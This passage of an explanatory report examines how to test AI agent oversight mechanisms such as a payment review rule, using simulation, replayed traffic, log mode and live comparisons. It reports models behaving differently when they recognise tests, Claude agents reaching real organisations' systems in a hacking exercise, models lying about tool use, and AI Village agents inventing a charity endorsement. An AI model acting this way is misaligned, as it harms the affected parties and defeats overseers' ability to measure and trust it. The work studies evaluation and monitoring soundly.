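Leaving variation out of a simulation matters when a few extreme cases cause most of the harm. Suppose the company pays a late fee whenever a review takes more than 24 hours. If every simulated reviewer takes four hours, the company pays no fees. Real reviewers might also average four hours, but take one hour for nine reviews in ten and 31 hours for the tenth. The company would then pay a late fee on one held payment in ten.

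The models did worse when several participants had to interpret one another's behaviour. In one experiment, customers chose whether to buy a product after seeing how long they would have to wait for it. Some customers knew whether the product was good, so the others could take a long wait as a sign that informed customers were buying it. None of the 11 models reproduced both of the experiment's findings. With the smallest Llama model, the informed customers made the sensible choice only 39 percent of the time, so the others could learn little from the wait. A simulated payment reviewer could likewise look careless because the simulated staff gave it useless explanations.

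Zhang and colleagues used older models without dedicated reasoning modes, so current models may match human behavior more closely. Larger models generally came closer to the human data. But in the experiments with a single decision-maker, the models were on average more rational than people, and a more capable model will not necessarily simulate a tired reviewer more realistically. People in Anthropic's approval experiment were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session, so a simulation without this decline would overstate how well the approval step works.

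A convincing conversation is poor evidence that a simulated reviewer makes decisions as a person would. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers often judge simulated people by whether they sound right for the role. A simulation can predict the effect of a new rule only if its simulated people also respond to changed incentives as real people would. Li and Tao warn that small changes in the wording of a role, the format of an agent's memory or the order of interactions can produce apparent effects unrelated to the rule.

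A matched comparison addresses part of this objection. If the company gives the reviewers the same description with and without the rule, the description alone cannot explain a difference in results, but it can still determine how large the difference is. The rule might stop 55 improper payments when the prompt describes the reviewer as "a careful financial controller" and 10 when it says "a busy manager". The company should repeat the comparison with several descriptions and treat a result that depends on the wording as unsettled.

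Li and Tao also argue that the environment often drives social outcomes more than conversation does. A tester studying random audits might only tell the agents that audits take place. This would measure the effect of the statement, but a real audit also finds errors, takes time and imposes penalties. The difference can matter, since enforced penalties worked much better than a written prohibition in the Cournot market experiment. Li and Tao offer an argument without measurements, so their paper does not establish how often such design errors overturn a simulated finding.

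### Restarts and lost approvals

Simulations usually run without interruption. Live systems restart after crashes, and operators regularly shut them down to install updates. These interruptions are a particular problem for approval steps, because an agent may have to store a paused action for hours.

*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines this problem in 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. All of them ran in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Platforms such as Docker are designed for disposable containers, so operators should keep anything important outside them. LangGraph lets an agent pause indefinitely for human approval and continue later from saved information. A developer who combines the two carelessly can lose data even when both work as documented.

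Of the 265 systems that needed to keep information between requests, 37.4 percent would lose it in a restart and 41.5 percent would lose it when an update replaced the container. The researchers could assess 56 systems that paused for human input, and 23 of them (41.1 percent) would lose the paused run in a restart.

These figures come from reading code, so Mastouri and colleagues also ran 12 of the systems and deliberately caused restarts, crashes and shutdowns. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. In the other two cases, the deployed software had safeguards that were not visible in the public code. They also predicted that a system would cope in eight cases. It did in seven, and the eighth test was inconclusive.

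At the payments company, a restart could erase a $2,000 payment that is waiting for review. If nobody notices, the supplier goes unpaid. If the agent starts the purchase again, the reviewer may see the same request twice.

Even with the information saved, LangGraph repeats the interrupted step when it resumes a run. If the agent had already sent the payment in that step, it could send it again unless the payment system recognises and rejects the repeated request. During a shutdown, LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker by default kills the program after 10 seconds. All eight production-server systems that could be assessed kept the 10-second limit.

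The percentages may not apply to companies' private systems, because the sample contains only public projects built with one toolkit. A company can easily check its own system by restarting its simulation while a payment is waiting for approval.

### When the agent recognises the test

A simulation can also mislead if the agent recognises that it is being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the agent behaves. Invented company names, round amounts or an unusually tidy inbox might reveal the test.

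Suppose an agent breaks the approval rule in 2 percent of the runs it takes for tests and in 10 percent of all other runs. If it recognises a share q of the simulated runs, the simulation will report

violation rate = q × 2% + (1 − q) × 10%

When the agent recognises 90 percent of the simulated runs, the rate is 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8 percent. When it recognises 5 percent, the rate is 0.1 + 9.5 = 9.6 percent. If the agent never suspects a test in live deployment, its rate there is 10 percent, so the first simulation understates the live rate by 7.2 percentage points and the second by 0.4. Running the first simulation a thousand more times would make the estimate of 2.8 percent more precise but would not reduce this error.

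An agent may also mistake real work for a test, so the same formula applies to live deployment with its own value of q. The bias is then

(q in simulation − q in deployment) × (2% − 10%)

The gap between simulated and deployed results disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings. The figures here are invented, but researchers have measured how often agents suspect a test on replayed and real traffic. The calculation assumes only that the agent behaves differently when it thinks a run is a test, not that it intends to deceive anyone.

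Evaluation awareness can distort the measured effect of a mechanism as well as the measured violation rate. Suppose a monitor blocks half of all violations. In the simulation that the agent recognises 90 percent of the time, the monitor lowers the violation rate from 2.8 to 1.4 percent. In deployment, it would lower the rate from 10 to 5 percent. The rate halves in both settings, but the drop of 1.4 percentage points in simulation is less than a third of the 5-point drop in deployment.

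The mechanism might also show the agent that it is being tested. Suppose the agent recognises 5 percent of runs without an approval step as tests, but 90 percent of runs with one, because the approval screen looks artificial. The violation rate falls from 9.6 to 2.8 percent even if the reviewers approve everything. Evaluation awareness is a confound here, and matching the invoices in the two conditions does not remove it. The company could check for it by including the same screen in both conditions and letting it block payments in only one.

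A simulation can also overstate how often an agent breaks a rule. An agent that believes nothing is real may take risks it would avoid if it thought it could hurt someone. If it breaks the rule in 10 percent of the runs it takes for tests and 2 percent of the others, and it recognises the simulation 90 percent of the time, the measured rate would be 9.2 percent, compared with 2 percent in live deployment.

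Krentsel and colleagues describe hacking exercises in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In three of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models reached the production systems of three organisations and assumed they were part of the exercise, despite evidence that the systems were real.

The case shows that an agent can believe nothing is real when its actions have real victims. It does not show how often the models would have attacked systems they knew were real. Three in 141,006 is also not the rate at which they would attack when given the chance, because many of the runs may have offered no route to an outside system.

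### Measuring and reducing the gap

Simulation is still useful despite these problems. Testers can run the same task in simulation and in deployment, as researchers have done with a vending business, measure how much the results differ, and correct the parts of the simulation that caused the largest errors.

They can also use a method from robotics called domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions widely so that the real ones are more likely to fall within the range. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this method to agents that use tools. It adds noisy text to the observations, distracting tools to the available actions, temporary errors to the transitions, and misleading descriptions that bias the agent's choice of tool. It uses the disturbed runs to train agents as well as test them. The payments company could similarly vary currencies, review times and restarts, and see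 when the rule stops working.

Such a test can also reduce what the company has to learn from live operation. Sixty improper payments a month exceed $500, so the rule stops 60 × c of them, where c is the share that reviewers catch. If each of these payments costs the company $1,000 and the reviews cost $15,000 a month, the rule pays for itself when c is above 25 percent. The company therefore needs to find out only whether its real reviewers catch clearly more than a quarter of the improper payments they see, and it doesn't have to simulate them perfectly.

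Randomisation covers only the conditions that the tester thought to vary. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for checking software written by agents, therefore relies on other safeguards to cover the rest. People approve the requirements, and the assumed conditions are corrected using evidence from live operation. The proposal also hides the tests from the agent that writes the software, so the agent cannot tailor its work to them.

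Planners can also come to trust a simulation gradually. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation of a graduation ceremony, developed with a university's emergency planners over about 16 months and eventually including 13,000 agents. The team began with scenarios that the planners could check against reality before simulating emergencies. The planners used the results to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, and did not treat them as forecasts. This supports using simulation to find weaknesses in a plan, but does not show that the simulated emergencies were accurate.

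A company choosing between mechanisms may not need accurate rates if the simulation ranks the mechanisms correctly. In the earlier evaluation-awareness example, a monitor that blocks half of all violations beats one that blocks a third, whether the starting rate is 2.8 or 10 percent. Zhang and colleagues' findings offer some indirect support, because their models often reproduced the direction of an effect even though they got the distribution wrong. But those experiments were about human decisions, not agent governance, and the published results may have been in the models' training data.

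A simulation can rank mechanisms in the wrong order if it overstates the effectiveness of one more than another. Suppose an automated monitor stops 40 of 100 improper payments in both simulation and deployment. Perfect simulated reviewers stop 60, so human review looks better in the simulation. Real reviewers stop only 30, so the company should have chosen the monitor.

In the language tests that Liu and colleagues cite, a reversal occurred in the ranking of models, though not of mechanisms. GPT-5 had the second-highest error rate of the five models with English requests but the lowest with Chinese requests. A company that had tested only in English would have rejected the best of the five models for its Chinese-speaking staff.

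## Testing on recorded traffic before release

A company that already runs agents can use its records as test cases, a method called replay. These records are better than invented cases because they contain the foreign currencies, misspelt brand names and ambiguous requests that somebody making up invoices might leave out.

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a detailed test of replay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

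### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. For the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, it had five steps:

1. The team drew a random sample of conversations with GPT-5.2 and cut each one off after a user's message. The part that remained, which could run to several exchanges, is the prefix.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next response to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searched these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded before.
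4. For each kind of misbehaviour, known or new, a language model with fixed instructions graded the responses. The team froze the instructions and used the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, the same grader examined real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the team compared the two sets of rates.

If the grader flags K of N regenerated responses, the forecast rate is

forecast rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

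The added half keeps the rate above zero when the grader finds nothing. This matters because the error is a ratio:

multiplicative error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

An error of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the actual rate. For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 responses per 100,000 and the actual rate was 39.0, an error of about 1.6.

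The same grader scores the conversations before and after release, so the comparison shows how well replay predicts the grader's count. If the grader misses some kind of lie in both sets, the forecast can match the later measurement even though both are too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to false claims about using a tool. They excluded business customers, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the main test mostly covers chat. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

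Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, according to OpenAI. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is limited evidence of accuracy. Some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecasts that roughly separate the common ones from the rare ones will have a high correlation.

A harder test for replay is predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The baseline was Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its published safety reports. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 cases over three releases. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of those cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

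Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremist content. Every model had scored zero on the prompts there, so the baseline predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the baseline 9 times. Replay therefore gave useful warning of large shifts in these categories, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecasts, which the team finalized before seeing the outcomes.

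Replay did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common as in the last release. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases later observed. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three.

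Five of the 20 behaviours show how mixed the results were. Rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
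| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay forecast suggested that this behaviour had nearly disappeared, but it had tripled. This miss accounts for almost nine-tenths of replay's shortfall against the no-change forecast. Without it, the two methods would have been roughly equally accurate, which would still not justify the extra work of a replay.

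Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But selecting behaviours that changed that much guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. For the other nine behaviours, where the no-change forecast was off by less than that, replay had the smaller error only three times. Before a release, nobody knows which group a behaviour will fall into. A developer could still investigate whenever replay predicts a large change, while accepting that replay may miss some large changes, as it did for calculator hacking.

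The p-values also depend on which version of the forecasts one uses:

| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors in both baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team improved its replay software between the first two versions, then found mistakes that had made both baselines look worse than they were. With those mistakes corrected, the only forecasts made before the release beat neither baseline at the usual 0.05 threshold. According to the study, the final p-value of 0.047 should not be treated as confirmation, because the team made the corrections after seeing the results.

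OpenAI developed the method, ran the test, supplied the grader and owns the data. It registered its forecasts in advance, which limited its freedom to choose a flattering analysis, and it published the corrections that made its method look worse, but outsiders still cannot repeat the main test.

There is less evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviour. The team knew of only one new kind of misalignment in these deployments, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. A retrospective audit of replayed conversations found it, but one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the method would find the next one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

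### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment.

Let F be the original forecast, from GPT-5.2's conversations, R the rate in the second replay, and P the actual rate. Then

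F / P = (F / R) × (R / P)

F and R come from the same model in the same test environment, so any difference between them is due to the change in conversations. R and P come from the same model and the same period of traffic, so a difference between them points to the environment. If F is 10 per 100,000, R is 20 and P is 30, the test environment lowered the rate by a third, from 30 to 20, and the older traffic halved that to 10, leaving the forecast at a third of the true rate.

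The two errors can also cancel. If F is 20, R is 10 and P is 20, the forecast looks perfect although each part is wrong by a factor of two. So a single accurate forecast is weak evidence that the replay is realistic.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay software generated responses differently from the live service, and they have since fixed the software. If they are right, later forecasts should be more accurate, but they have not yet reported new forecasts and outcomes to test this.

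Changes in traffic may be harder to correct. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks. The study suggests using the most recent conversations available. Because it replays only one response at a time, it does not capture how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

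### Whether a model can recognise a replay

Replay has a clearer advantage on evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each one was real use or a test. It classified 5.38 percent of real conversations, 5.12 percent of replayed ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

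These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier example, where an agent breaks the approval rule in 2 percent of the runs it classifies as tests and 10 percent of the others. With these figures, a replay would overstate the live violation rate by about 0.02 percentage points, while a traditional evaluation would understate it by about 7.5 points.

That calculation assumes that a model notices everything while working that a second copy of it notices when asked, so the study also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of awareness.

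| Sign of awareness in the reasoning | Real use | Replay | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

Replay was again close to real use, and much closer than the traditional tests were. A model could suspect that it is being tested without writing that down. The averages could also hide a difference in the few conversations that matter most for safety, because a request that could lead a model to misbehave may look like a test even when it comes from a real user.

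### Agents with simulated tools

A chat model only writes a reply, but an agent may delete a file or send a payment. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. It is often impossible to rebuild every file, website and service as it was during the original run.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the agent's tools. They replayed about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, replacing that model with GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services. When the new agent issued the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the recorded result, but the recording became less useful as the new agent departed further from the old run.

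To measure realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated ending for the same run and asked which was real. The simulated ending passed as real 11.6 percent of the time without the extra resources and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them. If the judge model were guessing, the share would be 50 percent. The team had refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed.

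When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the originals. This result tests only the environment, because the model and the traffic were the same. Most kinds of misbehaviour became more common in the GPT-5.5 replay, but the study gives no rates from after that model's release to compare with the forecast. The method has therefore passed tests of realism for agents, but its predictions have not yet been tested as they were in chat.

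People outside OpenAI can attempt the chat version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat prefixes and 1.75 with recent private ones. Tests using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore detect some large differences between chat models. Auditors of purchasing agents would have no comparable source, because companies rarely publish those agents' records.

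### Replaying a rule

Deployment simulation forecasts how a new model will behave, so the payments company could use it before moving its purchasing agents to a new model. It doesn't forecast the effects of a new rule. To test the $500 review step, the company has to apply the rule to recorded traffic.

Applying the rule to old records is easy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an automated checker that uses fixed logic, so it makes the same decision about a tool call whether it examines the call before it runs or long afterwards. Likewise, a rule that flags every payment above $500, when applied to last month's records, will flag exactly the payments it would have flagged at the time if the agents had acted the same way.

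Recorded traffic can't show what the agent would have done after the rule first held a payment. In the recording, that payment was approved and the agent moved on to its next task. Under the rule, the agent would have received a notice and might have waited, cancelled the order, asked its user or tried another route.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what a log can still establish. They compare the old and new rules at each step until the first deviation, the first point at which the rules produce different actions. This sorts the recorded runs into three groups:

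- If the rules never differ, the recorded outcome also holds under the new rule.
- If the new rule ends the run, the log shows everything up to that point, and the company must state what it counts as the cost of stopping.
- If the new rule blocks an action but lets the agent continue, the log does not show what happens next. The company needs similar recorded cases, new runs, or a range of possible outcomes.

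Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 monthly payments exceed $500, including 60 of the 100 improper ones. If the rule refused every payment over $500 and ended the task, a replay would show almost all of the rule's effect. The 40 smaller improper payments would still go through, and 940 legitimate payments would fail.

If the rule requires human review, the log shows the outcome for only the 9,000 smaller payments. Each of the other 1,000 could end in an improper payment or not, so the total under the rule could be anywhere from 40 to 1,040, compared with 100 now. Nobody would expect the upper end, but the log alone cannot rule it out. If reviewers catch half of the 60 improper payments among the 1,000 and agents don't make those payments another way, the total is 70. If agents then put ten of the rejected purchases on a saved company card, it is 80. The company must use another source to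 estimate the catch rate and the share of rejected payments that agents make another way.

Even a rule that ends the run can be hard to assess if the log doesn't record when the harm occurred. Zhao and colleagues describe a four-step run in which a monitor gives the third action a high risk score and the new rule stops the agent there. The rule would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the run, evaluators can't tell which case it was, and more runs logged the same way don't help. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the timing made the highest level of harm they could not rule out up to 2.5 times as high.

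The reasoning also assumes that nothing else changes when the rule starts and that the agents don't act on knowledge of the rule before it affects them. When Zhao and colleagues announced the rule in the agent's instructions, the replay mispredicted what the agent did. A company would probably tell its purchasing agents about the $500 threshold, which would violate the second assumption.

A recording's usefulness also depends on which rule was in force when the company made it. A log from a month without reviews can help assess a review threshold of $500 or $300. If the company was already reviewing payments above $500, the log is much less useful for assessing a $1,000 threshold, because it doesn't show what the agents would have done if $700 payments had gone through without review. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise recording under the most permissive rule that is still safe.

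### Continuing from the point of the block

When the recording runs out, a tester can sometimes restore the system to just before the block and let the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this to find which action caused a failed run. The software repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step, checking that each result matches the original exactly, then substitutes a different action and lets the agent finish on its own.

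As a control, the software also repeats the original action at the same step and lets the agent continue. Because a language model's choices vary, a second attempt may succeed even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the control's success rate removes that effect. A test of the $500 rule needs the same control, or the company may credit the rule with improvements that come from giving the agent another try.

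Zhao and colleagues measured how much rerunning blocked cases adds to what a log can show. They recorded 7,200 runs of agents doing tasks in a sandbox with nothing blocked. They then used the log to judge two rules that refuse risky commands but let the agent try again, and checked the results against fresh runs with each rule in force. They could not tell from the log alone whether either rule was acceptable. After rerunning only the cases each rule would have blocked, starting from saved states, they reached the same decision on both rules as they did from the fresh runs, with half as many calls to the agent as a full test would have needed.

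This worked because the sandbox could return to an earlier state. The payments company can restore its database, but it can't restore a supplier's stock, a reviewer's workload or an employee's patience. It could simulate these with a language model, as OpenAI simulates tools, but the part of the test that measures the rule's effect would again be a simulation.

Another solution is to block some actions while making the recording. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), researchers intervened at randomly chosen points while agents worked on standard test tasks. The logs then showed similar situations with and without an intervention, so the researchers could use one set of logs to estimate the effects of many policies. On simulated retail tasks, the estimates agreed well with the results of running the policies. A company that did this with real payments would be holding some of them, so the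 test would no longer be a replay.

### Running a rule in log mode

In log mode, the rule runs on live traffic but blocks nothing. Unlike a replay, this tests the rule on current agents and suppliers, and it shows whether the rule receives the data it needs from the real system. Neither method shows how an agent would respond to being blocked.

Log mode can therefore undercount the work a rule will create. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on computers with strict security settings. In runs where an agent hit the limit on outside network connections, the system refused an average of 10.5 attempts, mostly because the agents kept retrying. Without the limit, the first connection might have succeeded and left a single log entry. If purchasing agents similarly resubmitted held payments, 1,000 payments flagged in log mode could become several thousand review requests once the rule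 was enforced.

Anthropic's test of the approval monitor in Claude Code also measured the monitor's decisions but not their consequences. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the monitor would have blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. In use, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually does so or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. The 0.4 percent figure measures how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work, but not how often the agent's second attempt is safe.

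*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal uses log mode in the system through which more than 12,000 of its developers reach language models. New spending limits first run without blocking anyone, partly so that a faulty rule cannot cut off the whole company. During this period, users can see how close they are to the limit, so some may spend less before it takes effect. The trial would then understate how many people would have reached the limit had they not changed their habits. The paper reports no results from these trials.

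*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) presents results from a single AI agent system, which Wu runs himself. His monitor checks the system's daily reports for errors that the system has turned into believable text. In one earlier case, the system had written an analysis of a "platform crisis" from captured error pages. In log mode, the monitor only records its findings. Once enforced, the findings lower the system's quality scores and alert a person.

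On its first run with live data, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings, which repeat the same words for legitimate reasons. The alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed the cause before it could affect anything. The monitor then ran for 26 days in log mode and flagged no reports. Before reading these data, Wu had set three conditions for enforcement: no recurring false alarm could remain, running the monitor on clean days had to cost almost nothing, and the monitor had to either make one confirmed catch or flag nothing throughout. The monitor met all three, and Wu turned on enforcement in late July 2026.

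In the 12 days of enforcement that Wu could observe, the monitor again flagged nothing. Wu therefore reports its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, as undefined. Either the system made no errors that the monitor should have caught, or the monitor missed them. The second explanation is possible because, in earlier tests on stored examples, the monitor caught all six errors of the kinds Wu designed it for but none of four new kinds. The trial supports the claim that the monitor causes few false alarms, but provides almost no evidence of how many errors it prevents.

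Wu also found two faults in the enforcement software. While preparing the change, he saw that the setting meant to turn enforcement on never reached the program. On the first day of enforcement, an audit showed that the monitor added its findings only after the system had prepared its quality scoring, so they could not affect the scores. Weeks of clean results in log mode had revealed neither fault, because log mode does not use that part of the software. The payments company could run the $500 rule in log mode for a month and still find, on the day it starts enforcing the rule, that a $600 payment goes through.

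## Measuring a mechanism's effect in live operation

Once the payments company enforces the $500 rule on real payments, it can count the improper payments that occur with the review step (Y₁), but not the number that would have occurred without it (Y₀). Live studies differ mainly in what they use in place of Y₀.

| Design | What stands in for Y₀ | What it rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
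| Observation alone | Nothing | Claims that something never happens | Every other possible cause of the outcome |
| Before-and-after | The same system at an earlier time | Lasting differences between one system and another | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Concurrent randomised comparison | Agents or tasks without the mechanism in the same weeks | Changes over time, and systematic differences in who gets the mechanism | Interference, and selection into the trial |
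| Switching by period | The same system in periods without the mechanism | Steady trends, and interference between agents in the same period | Effects that last into the next period |

### What observation can show

The AI Village is a live project in which agents built on different companies' models pursue shared goals, such as raising money for charity. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started it with four agents working two hours a day. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project now has 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent has a memory file and its own virtual computer, and can email people outside the project.

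When their goal was to reduce global poverty, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. By the end they said that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90 percent.

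One such case shows that these agents can invent an endorsement. It also suggests a cause, since the agents work from summaries of their own past, which can keep a conclusion but lose the evidence behind it. But the case doesn't show how often this happens or whether a different memory system would have prevented it. To find out, someone would have to run similar agents with a memory that keeps the original emails.

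The Village has also tried voting as a coordination mechanism. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. The others could vote out suspects. DeepSeek's agent claimed that GPT-5's untidy indentation encoded an egg, and the group voted GPT-5 out, although the indentation encoded nothing. The group also voted out Claude Code after a technical failure, and let the decision stand when a human administrator explained what had happened. So a vote can remove an agent on worthless evidence, and a human correction may not reverse it. The Village never tested whether voting makes more such mistakes than a single appointed judge would.

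Observation alone can easily make reminders to idle agents look effective, because an agent that would have resumed work anyway also appears to respond. The Village used automatic reminders of this kind when Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept giving up early, once with 80 minutes left. Kozobarich writes that only repeated reminders brought it back to work, but it might have resumed without them. Withholding a random half of the reminders would show whether they made a difference.

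### Before and after: the Governor deployment

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) compares an agent system before and after a mechanism called Governor was added. The system, DunCrew, handles tasks such as programming, web searches and writing documents. Governor labels each of the agent's actions as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and checks for troublesome sequences. For example, after 12 exploring actions in a row, it inserts a warning to stop and rethink into the agent's instructions. Governor does not block any actions, and the agent may ignore the warning.

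Deng activated Governor on 31 March 2026 and compared the next four days with the previous four. Tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, determine most of its running cost.

| Period | Tasks | Successful | Success rate | Mean tokens | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (27–30 March) | 101 | 89 | 88.1% | 275,000 | 22.2 |
| After (31 March–3 April) | 246 | 232 | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.0 |
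| After, at least one rule fired | 193 | 186 | 96.4% | 179,000 | 16.3 |
| After, no rule fired | 53 | 46 | 86.8% | 65,000 | 5.6 |

The counts of successful tasks are calculated from the percentages in the paper. They are consistent with its separate statement that 26 of the 347 tasks failed, 12 before and 14 after.

Success rose by 6.2 percentage points and token use fell by 44 percent. The standard error of the difference in success rates is

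√(0.881 × 0.119 / 101 + 0.943 × 0.057 / 246) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.8 to +13.1 points. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, and just compatible with no benefit at all.

Governor applies a chi-square test to its own rules and acts only if the result exceeds 3.841. The same test on the totals in the table gives 3.1, or just under 4.0 without the test's correction for small samples, so the result is borderline. Both calculations treat the tasks as independent. If several tasks came from the same project and tended to succeed or fail together, the true uncertainty is larger.

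Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the fall in token use, which looks more impressive, because the paper reports only averages without the spread of the data. The paper also gives a mean task length of 8.7 steps for all 347 tasks, but its means for the two periods imply an overall mean of 16.4.

#### What else changed that week

Deng froze the agent's standing instructions for all eight days, and the project's version history shows that the last edit was made three days before the study began. The tools, skill templates and underlying model also stayed the same. Keeping all of these fixed removes an important group of confounds.

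The tasks probably changed. DunCrew handled about 25 a day before Governor and 62 a day after. The first four days, Friday to Monday, included a weekend, while the next four ran from Tuesday to Friday. If people gave the agent many more small jobs during the working week, the average steps and tokens per task would have fallen even if Governor had no effect.

Deng acknowledges that the user may also have learned, for instance by describing tasks more clearly or no longer assigning the kinds that tended to fail. The agent could have learned too, because DunCrew keeps a memory between tasks. This memory is unlikely to explain much, since the agent searched it in only 51 tasks and 77 percent of the searches found nothing.

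The rules changed during the test. Deng derived them from 92 earlier task records, then revised the thresholds as new results came in. Governor at first warned after eight explorations in a row, and later after 12. Deng also switched off a rule against long tasks after the full set of 347 records, which includes the test period, showed that long tasks usually succeed. The 94.3 percent success rate therefore combines results from different versions of Governor, and the final version still needs a test on new tasks. Deng also designed Governor, ran the deployment and analysed the results, so someone with an interest in the outcome made many of the choices.

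#### Why the tasks where a rule fired are a poor guide

Tasks in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for the other tasks. Deng takes this as a sign that the warnings are associated with good outcomes. But a rule triggered by 12 explorations in a row can fire only in a task that lasts at least 12 steps. The tasks where no rule fired averaged 5.6 steps, and Deng notes that the failures among them came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. Those early failures lower the success rate of the group without warnings, whether or not the warnings help.

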